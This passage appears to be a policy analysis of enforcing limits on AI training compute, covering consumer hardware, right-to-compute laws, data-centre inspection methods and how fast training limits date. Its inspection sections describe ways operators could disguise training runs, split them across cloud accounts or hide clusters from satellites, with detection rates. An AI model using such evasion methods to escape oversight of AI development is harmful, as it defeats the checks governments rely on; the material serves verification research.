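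Plan A argues that governments can leave consumer hardware alone for now. It estimates that training one frontier model on such hardware would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government organizing something on that scale, but says it couldn't do so in secret.

A rough calculation shows what the estimate depends on. Suppose the world has 7 billion phones and computers that average 5 trillion operations per second. If 7.5% of them ran at full speed for 100 days, they would perform 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP. If slow connections and small memories wasted 95% of that, the useful total would be 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, a little over twice Grok-3's training compute. These assumptions are crude, but they suggest that the paper's range is reasonable if the losses are heavy. A training method that wasted only half of the computing would need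 a tenth as many devices to reach the same useful total.

The argument is also much stronger for Plan A than for a treaty with a low ceiling. On the same assumptions, about 460,000 devices could reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. In 2020, more than a million volunteers lent their computers to Folding@home, which simulates proteins, although its jobs split into independent pieces far more easily than training does. The authorities would hear about such a training project because its organizer would have to recruit in public, but they could hardly dismiss it as impossible.

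Under Plan A's exemption for consumer hardware, governments might still have to step in if production seemed on course to reach about twice its current level. At today's growth rate, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Plan A's greater concern is that advanced AI could cause an economic boom in which factories made many times as many devices, so that one organization could quietly buy the equivalent of 5 to 10% of today's stock.

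Governments could then use cap-and-trade, redesigned chips or both. Under cap-and-trade, officials decide how much computing power manufacturers can sell in a year and issue permits for that amount, which companies can trade. The permit price works like a tax, and hardware buyers don't need a licence. Manufacturers could sell as many redesigned chips as they liked without permits.

The effect on prices would depend on what each permit covered. Suppose a permit covered a trillion operations per second and cost $2. A laptop that performs 10 trillion would cost $20 more, but an RTX 4090, at 330 trillion, would cost $660 more. If officials instead issued one permit per device, the charge would be the same for a cheap phone as for a gaming card. Counting operations fits the purpose better, but it would put most of the cost on gamers, film editors and others who buy fast cards for reasons unrelated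 to AI.

Countries would also have to divide the permits among themselves. Plan A includes a similar cap on robots, and *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, predicts that dividing it would be the hardest part to negotiate. Shares based on population would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, while the United States would object to shares based on how many robots each country already has. For laptops and phones, countries would also have to decide whether a permit should count against the country that makes the device or the one that buys it. This choice would matter a great deal because China makes a large share of the world's supply.

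### Redesigned chips

Alexander expects manufacturers to switch to redesigned chips soon after a tax begins. In practice, those would be chips too slow to be useful for AI. The RTX 5090 D is a small step toward such a chip. Nvidia reduced its AI speed by 29% but kept all its graphics cores, which shows that a manufacturer can reduce a chip's AI speed without removing graphics cores.

However, a 29% reduction wouldn't stop anyone from training models. Making a national stock of gaming cards useless for training would require perhaps a tenfold or hundredfold cut, which would also harm upscaling and other graphics that rely on the same circuits. Limiting memory and the links between cards might harm training more and games less. A gaming PC normally needs only one card, so its owner would hardly notice a slow connection to others. This is one reason Nvidia could leave its fast connector off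 the RTX 4090.

The change would also take years to have much effect. If people replace their computers every six years on average, at a steady rate, half of the old machines will still be in use three years after the redesign. Governments would therefore need to act well before the total became dangerous, so Plan A's early trigger makes more sense.

Another kind of redesign would let fast chips run only programs digitally signed by an approved body. Phones and games consoles already work roughly like this, and billions of people accept it. But Apple and Sony chose those restrictions for their own products, and anyone who dislikes them can buy a PC that runs whatever its owner wants. A legal requirement for all fast chips would remove that alternative.

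### What owners object to

Many people who build their own computers would rather pay a tax on a machine than accept a lock that gives someone else partial control of it for as long as it lasts. They also doubt that the lock would stay limited to AI, since a government that could block one kind of program could later block others.

Some hobbyists run retired server hardware at home because it is cheap. A rule that covered "AI chips" by type, with no minimum amount, would restrict these machines even after they had become slower than a new gaming card. The MIRI draft avoids most of this problem by allowing up to 16 H100s' worth of computing power. Hobbyists have suggested instead exempting whatever a household socket can power. This test is simple, but an American socket supplies up to 1,800 watts, enough for two H100s, and most European sockets supply considerably more. The exempt amount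 of computing power would also rise as chips became more efficient.

Supporters of a strict rule reply that such owners are few and that their inconvenience matters little compared with a risk of extinction. But a government also has to win votes from people who doubt that risk.

Home computers also matter for privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, points out that once companies stop releasing new models for download, up-to-date models will run only on monitored computers. Plan A promises that some services won't store what users type. But according to the critique, the strongest form of that promise would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without it. If most business and political work passes through AI by then, governments could read nearly all of it.

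One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work without the ban on downloadable models and with a much larger private share. This concession suggests that the plan could loosen its rules for home users but not its control of data centres. A government that kept the ban would have a stronger duty to protect private use elsewhere.

### If training needs less computing

Plan A's estimate of 5 to 10% assumes roughly today's algorithms, but algorithms get more efficient every year. A reader who responded to *AI 2040*, the full AI Futures Project scenario containing Plan A, shared the MIRI authors' worry that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted similar penalties for spreading such research. If such a method were published, both the exemption for consumer devices and the controls on data centres would fail.

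Another reader thought this unlikely because they estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. Researchers need big experiments to find improvements, and many improvements help only at a large scale. If so, restricting data centres also slows the research that would make home computers dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, said he was open to restricting research if there were political support and a way to limit the damage, but he worried that such restrictions would make public judgement of AI's risks worse.

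A drafter who expects gradual progress can use a trigger like Plan A's if it counts efficiency as well as the number of devices. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same laptops can train a model that used to need twice as many, so Plan A's doubling of production would in effect have happened without any extra devices. After a sudden breakthrough, a tax or redesign could do little about the billions of unrestricted machines already in people's homes.

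### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have been considering laws that would make all of these options harder to adopt. Montana's governor signed the first on April 17, 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), a government action that restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources for lawful purposes", and so infringes their rights to property and free expression, must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

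This resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights. Suppose Montana taxed every gaming card to reduce the risk from advanced AI. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that the tax was necessary and burdened no more people than it had to. The state would probably lose, because there is almost no evidence that Montana's gamers contribute to the risk. A limit on clusters of thousands of AI chips that exempted consumer devices would be much easier to defend.

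If the state made training above some limit a crime, that training would no longer be a "lawful" purpose, and the act might not protect it. A judge would probably resist this reading, since it would let the state avoid the test by passing the restriction the test was meant to apply to.

The law covers companies' data centres as well as individuals' laptops. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that it defines computational resources to include almost any tool, system or infrastructure for processing or storing data. Critics expect large companies to benefit most, while supporters see the breadth as an advantage. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative legislators and businesses to write model bills, drafted its *Right to Compute Act* in nearly the same words as Montana's law. ALEC argues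 that such a law moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

More states have considered these laws than have passed them:

- **New Hampshire** would have been the second state to adopt one, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. The bill went to further study after a Senate vote in May 2026 and did not become law, as Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records. A separate proposal to put the right into the state constitution had already failed in January.
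- **Ohio**'s bill got through a House committee on June 10, 2026, with amendments. Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* showed no vote by the full House as of August.
- **South Carolina** legislators introduced a bill modelled on Montana's in January 2026, according to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), which supports these laws.
- **Idaho**'s version didn't get past the committee stage.

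Right-to-compute laws mainly restrain cities and state agencies. Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would stop them from restricting lawful computing without a compelling reason, but it expressly exempts the legislature. Montana's act has no such exemption, but it is an ordinary statute, so the legislature can amend it or override it with a later law. A constitutional amendment like New Hampshire's would have been much harder to undo.

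No state law can block a valid federal one, because the US Constitution puts federal law first. If Congress taxed gaming cards or required redesigned chips, Montana's act wouldn't protect people there. Laws like Montana's are a bigger obstacle to a city that wants to block a data centre, or to a state agency that tries to limit computing without new legislation.

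## Inspecting what general-purpose machines are running

Any state or federal limit on training depends on finding out what computers are doing. Counting the chips in a building isn't enough, because the same chips can train a model one day and answer customers' questions or forecast the weather the next.

### Why one chip can do all three

A processor carries out whatever instructions its owner loads. A weather simulation, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly updates the temperature, pressure and wind in each box from the values in the boxes around it. Like training and inference, this is done by multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers, so the same circuits can do all three.

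The jobs still leave different traces, which an inspector could look for in several places.

| Where to look | What an inspector could learn | What the operator gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and in what rhythm | Little at a building's meter, more at a single chip |
| Network traffic | Which chips work together and how much data they exchange | The data itself, if a device copies it |
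| Memory contents | Which model is loaded, and whether gradients sit beside it | The model |
| Code | Whether the program changes parameters | The developer's methods |
| Logs | Who used which chips, and for how long | Customer relationships |

Logs are the easiest to collect and also the easiest for an operator to falsify.

### Rice's theorem

Reading the code seems the most direct approach, but it has a mathematical limit. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless that is true of all programs or of none.

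Suppose a program searches the whole numbers one by one for an exception to an unproved conjecture, and produces a trained model only if it finds one. To predict whether this program will ever produce a model, an inspector would have to settle the conjecture. A procedure that could predict this for every program could also determine whether any given search will end, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can.

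Rice's theorem therefore rules out a universal scanner that reads any program and certifies that it will never train a model. It still allows inspection, because the theorem is about all programs, and an inspector can require operators to declare their jobs and reject programs that are too obscure to check. The theorem is also about what a program would do with unlimited time and memory, while an inspector usually needs to know only what a particular machine did last week. An inspector can also use a power meter without reading the program.

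Kimpson (2026) argues in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that abnormal behaviour is hard to spot when almost anything is allowed, but that if an agreement makes operators declare every job, any undeclared job is an anomaly by definition. Detecting undeclared jobs is easier than the task of Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to pick out one unwanted program among everything a gaming card might run.

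### The inspection sequence

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check that data centres aren't carrying out large training runs. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips and exclude sites with too little computing power to matter. Operators would declare what the remaining machines were doing, and inspectors would test those declarations by classifying the work from outside signals and re-running samples of it.

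Exempting small groups of chips from inspection saves the most effort. An H100 at half its top speed performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so reaching the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP takes about 562,000 chip-hours. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft allows outside a monitored facility, would need four years. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about two weeks. The exemption therefore works well for the ban, but it would let some runs that should be monitored escape monitoring.

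Spreading training over many sites weakens exclusion further. Scher and Thiergart give the example of several 5,000-chip clusters carrying out one large run together, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

Declarations are checked by compute accounting, which works like a financial audit. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s, which gives it 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm declared jobs that used 650,000 of them, at most 70,000 are unexplained, far too few for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Over eight such months, though, the unexplained hours could add up to enough for one.

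To confirm a job, inspectors can repeat part of it. The operator hands over the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different stages, and the inspectors check that running the code on one copy produces the next. They don't need to repeat much. If an operator had falsified 1% of 10,000 segments, re-running 300 at random would expose at least one with a probability of about 95%. (The results may differ in the last few digits, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so inspectors have to allow a small tolerance.)

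A matching result proves that the declared work is genuine, but not that the machine did nothing else. Re-running the work also requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

If the checks leave too much doubt, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would keep verifying that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort because someone can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Shutdown is also the harshest outcome for an owner who has done nothing wrong but can't prove it.

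### Recognizing training from signals

Cloud companies can roughly classify what customers are running from billing data, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites research that used more detailed records to tell AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but cautions that the result may not hold for the most advanced models in commercial data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for large numbers of chips, steady work near top speed, and the communication patterns that arise when developers split a model across machines.

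The broadest test so far used counters built into the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work.

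Even with those error rates, most alarms could be false, because most of what a monitored chip does may be something other than training. If 1% of the recordings from a data centre contained training, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false. An inspector could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. The classifier caught every disguise once it had learned from examples. When they used knowledge of how it worked to design new disguises, it caught between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several GPUs was harder to hide than training on one, which is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs.

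The method also depends on counter readings, which the owner's software could misreport. Rahman and Tajdari say the method would need tamper-resistant readings, signed data and protected monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for timing and memory measurements that would still be useful if inspectors could trust neither the GPU nor the computer it sits in.

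An inspector could avoid the problem by attaching a separate sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on.

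The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the parameters, because memory speed limits that step more than arithmetic does. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, each against a classifier trained on the other three. The classifiers caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

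### Comparing a machine with its declaration

These classifiers need examples of training. Kimpson instead built a detector using only examples of permitted work, which were recordings of an H200's electrical current while it was idle, processing prompts or generating text. The detector flagged anything that didn't match. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it also caught all 188 episodes of training that he had mixed into ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

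The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An estimate based on a single alarm is very uncertain, but it shows why results from one chip don't transfer directly to a data centre. Inspectors might respond only when many chips triggered alarms together, as they would during a large training run.

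The detector's accuracy depends on its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which nobody could overlook. When he included a little training in the recordings, the detector raised no alarm during hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made, then test the detector with training they had arranged themselves.

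An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI work and a training program that discarded every update, leaving the model unchanged, both set off the detector. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation rather than directly to a finding of guilt. His experiment used a model with 168 million parameters. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have far more kinds of work to record.

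### How much work a power meter can account for

A meter could also help with compute accounting, since every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on Nvidia's A100, with most of the variation due to the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy varied by a factor of two, depending largely on the values being multiplied.

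An inspector who sees a high energy reading therefore can't tell whether the declared work used a lot of energy or the machine did something extra. In tests, Kimpson and colleagues ran hidden work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity without using more energy than honest work might have. They calculated an upper limit of 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

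The limit falls to 5.9% only if inspectors re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed, and make assumptions about the kind of work an operator might hide. Inspectors cannot yet verify the clock speed in practice. If the same percentage held for a site with 10,000 H100s, which nobody has tested, the unexplained capacity could still deliver 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. A power meter is useful in an audit mainly when inspectors can combine its readings with other evidence.

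### Metering a whole building

The same researchers got better results when they tried to identify what kind of work was running. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together, then exchange results while drawing less power. The cycle takes about a second, and in a big run the whole building's power use rises and falls with it. In inference, the chips handle requests at different times, so their power use has no steady rhythm.

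Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. In five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the recordings, but over a full day the program detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

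In small experiments, models trained with that disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality, so an operator who used it would hit a FLOP limit sooner.

However, all of the power recordings were simulated. The program detects a regular rhythm, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off. Training methods that let chips work separately for longer would also weaken the signal, and developers are already pursuing them for reasons other than avoiding detection.

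### Training split into smaller jobs

A developer might divide a large run among several cloud accounts to keep each part below a reporting threshold, as money launderers split up bank deposits. In the AAAI conference paper *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to detect this using records that cloud companies mostly keep already.

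Their first step checks whether each job's total operations, speed and bandwidth between machines exceed set thresholds. It classifies a job that exceeds all three as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two as possible training. The second step adds up a customer's possible training jobs if they run one after another, or side by side while exchanging a lot of data. If the total is over the legal limit, someone inspects the jobs.

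The threshold for a single job has to be much lower than the legal limit. If the law covers runs above 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for each job. If a customer ran 40 jobs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, each would then count as a possible training job, and their total of 1.2 × 10^26 would trigger an inspection.

Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job. Fake traffic doesn't reduce the arithmetic that training needs, so a job that exceeds the thresholds will still exceed them. The method would also flag large climate simulations, but they accept such false alarms because fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs. This would no longer be true at the MIRI draft's ceiling, because a thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days and probably far more than ten companies can rent out that many.

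The paper contains no experiments, and its method depends on cloud companies verifying their customers' identities and sharing reports with each other or a regulator. Seferis and Fist note that it would fail if jobs could train almost independently, exchanging very little data. They thought such training was unlikely to work at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite used models with at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a model since trained over the internet, has 72 billion, so this weakness deserves more attention than they gave it.

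### Finding machines that nobody declared

These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest site satellites can find uses about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. A site of that size can fit in a small building, but its big cooling towers or water-cooled chillers look out of place there. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

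In the one test cited, a classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hundred H100s use about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of mid-size businesses.

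Sales records and company documents cover more chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It linked another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, which leaves about 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, and guess that around a million would still be unaccounted for, which is enough for 62,500 clusters of 16 chips.

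Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, though it didn't try to cover smaller data centres.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a policy stops working. They express it in FLOP or an equivalent measure, such as the size of a facility. A lower limit on training makes enforcement harder, because a violation then needs fewer chips, which more people can afford.

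The table shows how many H100s, running at half their top speed, it would take to reach each total in a year. It assumes one kilowatt per chip, as Koopmanschap and Barten do.

| Training total (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Chance of finding the site from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 64,000 | 64 megawatts | Good, unless someone hides it well |
| 10^26 | 6,400 | 6.4 megawatts | Unreliable from satellites |
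| 10^25 | 640 | 640 kilowatts | Poor; it resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10^24 | 64 | 64 kilowatts | Very poor; it fits in a container |

On these assumptions, satellite monitoring fails below about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It could help enforce the ceiling of 10^27 in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, but it would be nearly useless for the MIRI draft's 10^24. More efficient chips or deliberate concealment would make it less effective, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100s.

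A low ceiling could still be enforced by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspections of known facilities and tracking of new chips to work much better, because neither requires a search. If officials tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would have to look for hidden chips only among those sold before the treaty began, so today's untracked chips matter more than the limits of satellites.

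### Trade secrets and privacy

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's risks. American and Chinese developers would each have good reason to worry about an inspector from the other country standing beside the machines that hold their models. A purely domestic rule would avoid that problem, but information could still leak to competitors at home.

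Outside sensors can still expose private information, even though they seem less intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered a model's design and parameters from physical signals, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from traces of how a model had processed it. A drafter could reduce the risk by limiting how often a sensor takes readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the original readings, and the building-level method needs only two readings a second.

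In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that verification could also slow innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, having both sides vet the sensors, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s would extend inspection to much smaller numbers of chips.

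Re-running a job exposes the most information, since it requires the code, the data and often the model. Secure hardware might eventually allow a check that reveals only whether a job matched what was declared. Baker and colleagues consider this promising, but say such hardware still has unsolved technical problems and some existing chips may need replacing.

### What inspectors could use now

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, devices that copy network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and need little new technology, and interviews could also support the MIRI draft's inspection of research. How well these three work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

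| Method | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable wherever inspectors have access |
| Cloud customer and billing records | Companies keep them, but share little with each other |
| Satellite images | Usable above about 10 megawatts |
| Chip counters | Tested on nine GPU models; inspectors can't yet rely on the readings |
| Current probe on a chip | Tested on single H200s |
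| Power meter on a building | Meters exist; training detection tested only in simulation |
| Re-running declared jobs | Possible in principle; lacks a data centre that both sides trust |
| Network monitors and secure activity records on chips | Proposals that need more research |

In a 2024 review of the field, Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of methods needed years of development, and argued that physical inspections could often replace the missing technology. A treaty could therefore begin before the sensors and secure chips were ready, but in the first years inspectors would need the kind of access that companies are most reluctant to give.

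## Combining the limits and keeping them current

A limit on training runs works much better alongside a limit on the computing power that anyone can keep out of inspectors' sight. The MIRI draft sets this second limit at 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and achieve half their top speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. (With 16-bit numbers, both would take twice as long.)

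Either limit would be weak alone. If the draft had only the ceiling on runs, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed it in 12 days, probably before anyone found the building. If it had only the cluster limit, inspectors would have access to every large data centre but no rule about what the machines could train. With both, a violator would have to train in front of inspectors, hide a larger cluster, or keep a small one running for two years.

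Of the four proposals with numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three limit both total computation and computing speed. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for clusters faster than 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s, and prohibits those faster than 10^19. *Keep the Future Human* sets both speeds ten times higher. Both proposals require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, the fastest unlicensed cluster would take more than three years to reach that total under *A Narrow Path* and 116 days under *Keep the Future Human*, so *Keep the Future Human* relies much more on someone checking the runs themselves.

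This arithmetic assumes that small clusters stay separate. A hundred groups with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they trained one model together without losing efficiency. The MIRI draft counts chips that share a job as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors might not notice it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests several responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters (which the draft already does), lowering their maximum size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, concedes that lowering the maximum size would make tracking more intrusive and that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

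The two limits also do little to stop people running finished models. According to Barnett, the parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold one of these models. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even clusters this small.

### How fast a run limit dates

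Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year, a rate taken from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 after about 4.2 years. The permitted cluster that now needs two years to train a model with that capability would then need a week.

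The two-year margin shrinks to about 20 months if a developer with 16 H100s could use the latest published methods. The quickest plan would be to wait almost nine months and then train for eleven, because the better algorithms would save more time than the wait adds.

The threefold rate may be too low. A month after the draft appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each score level on an index of ten benchmarks. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The paper's overall estimate for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

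The results for individual levels varied from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which led one commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* to call the method unreliable. Later models may also be better tuned to the tests, which would improve their scores more than their ability to do real work. But the commenter agreed that threefold was too low, and expected the computing needed to match one DeepSeek model's score to fall about 13-fold in a year.

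Ho now gives a higher figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, he guesses tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his guess could easily change. He thinks much of the gain comes from better data, including data that stronger models generate. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the computing.

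Part of the progress depends on having a stronger model to copy. If a treaty stopped everyone from training new frontier models, this source of progress would eventually run out. But developers could still copy existing models, so the computing power needed to match them could keep falling for some time.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) supports a lower rate. It finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about a threefold yearly fall to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a figure of 3.22 for open models on one science test, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. These figures are based on the price of running models, which developers can lower by spending more on training, so they are only a rough check on a training limit.

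### Gains that depend on scale

Some of what looks like steady progress may come from using more computing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with old and new methods and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same error. Most newer methods cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The exception was the transformer. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with the size of the run, from about 8-fold at one error level to 29-fold at a lower one.

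Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the larger runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small runs of about 10^16 FLOP, they estimated a gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the gain from better hardware.

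If this is right, limiting the size of runs would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because methods that work best at large scale can look unimpressive in small experiments. The MIRI ceiling would then stay effective for longer than the threefold rate implies.

This evidence is less reassuring about what someone could do with 16 H100s. The 2023 runs in the extrapolation used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which a permitted cluster can reach in under ten days. A run of that size is big enough to benefit from the methods that explain most of the past gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a long-term limit on computing might lead researchers to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Past progress favoured large runs partly because the leading companies could keep making them larger.

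The evidence for scale dependence is also thin. As Ho points out, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude further. The experiments also left out reasoning training and did not test better data.

| Source of the rate | Fall in computing needed per year | Time for a 10^24 capability to cost 10^22 | Fall over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years | 9-fold |
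| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 27-fold |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 1.5 years | 8,000-fold |

A drafter can't choose between these four rates with any confidence. The difference matters because there is time for ordinary legislation if a limit lasts six years, but not if it lasts 18 months. All four also describe a period when people did most of the research. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would work far less well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

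### Cheaper and more plentiful chips

Hardware improves more slowly and more predictably. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives almost the same rate, about 1.5-fold a year, for the past six decades of computing.

Better chips would let more people afford a permitted cluster but wouldn't make it more powerful, because the MIRI draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the price of computing power equal to 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $94,000 in 4.2 years. By then, at the threefold annual rate, a cluster of that size could train in a week a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today.

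If gaming cards improved at the same rate from the RTX 5090 onwards, a single card would exceed the 16-H100 limit on speed in about 2034. They have been improving much more slowly, so that date is probably too early. But a limit fixed in H100-equivalents would eventually cover a home computer, which is the opposite of the problem with a limit in kilowatts.

Chips inside monitored data centres cause a different problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop advancing AI but keep adding computing power. The later a country broke the agreement, the faster it would catch up with the frozen frontier and the less time the other country would have to respond. In the paper's main example, computing power doubles every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years.

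A shorter warning time requires more monitoring. In this example, after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile until month 31.8. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and they depend on assumptions about how much each country gains. But the mechanism seems sound, and it gives negotiators a reason to limit growth in the chip supply as well as the use of chips. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China jointly cap annual production of AI chips for this purpose.

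### Ways to change the numbers

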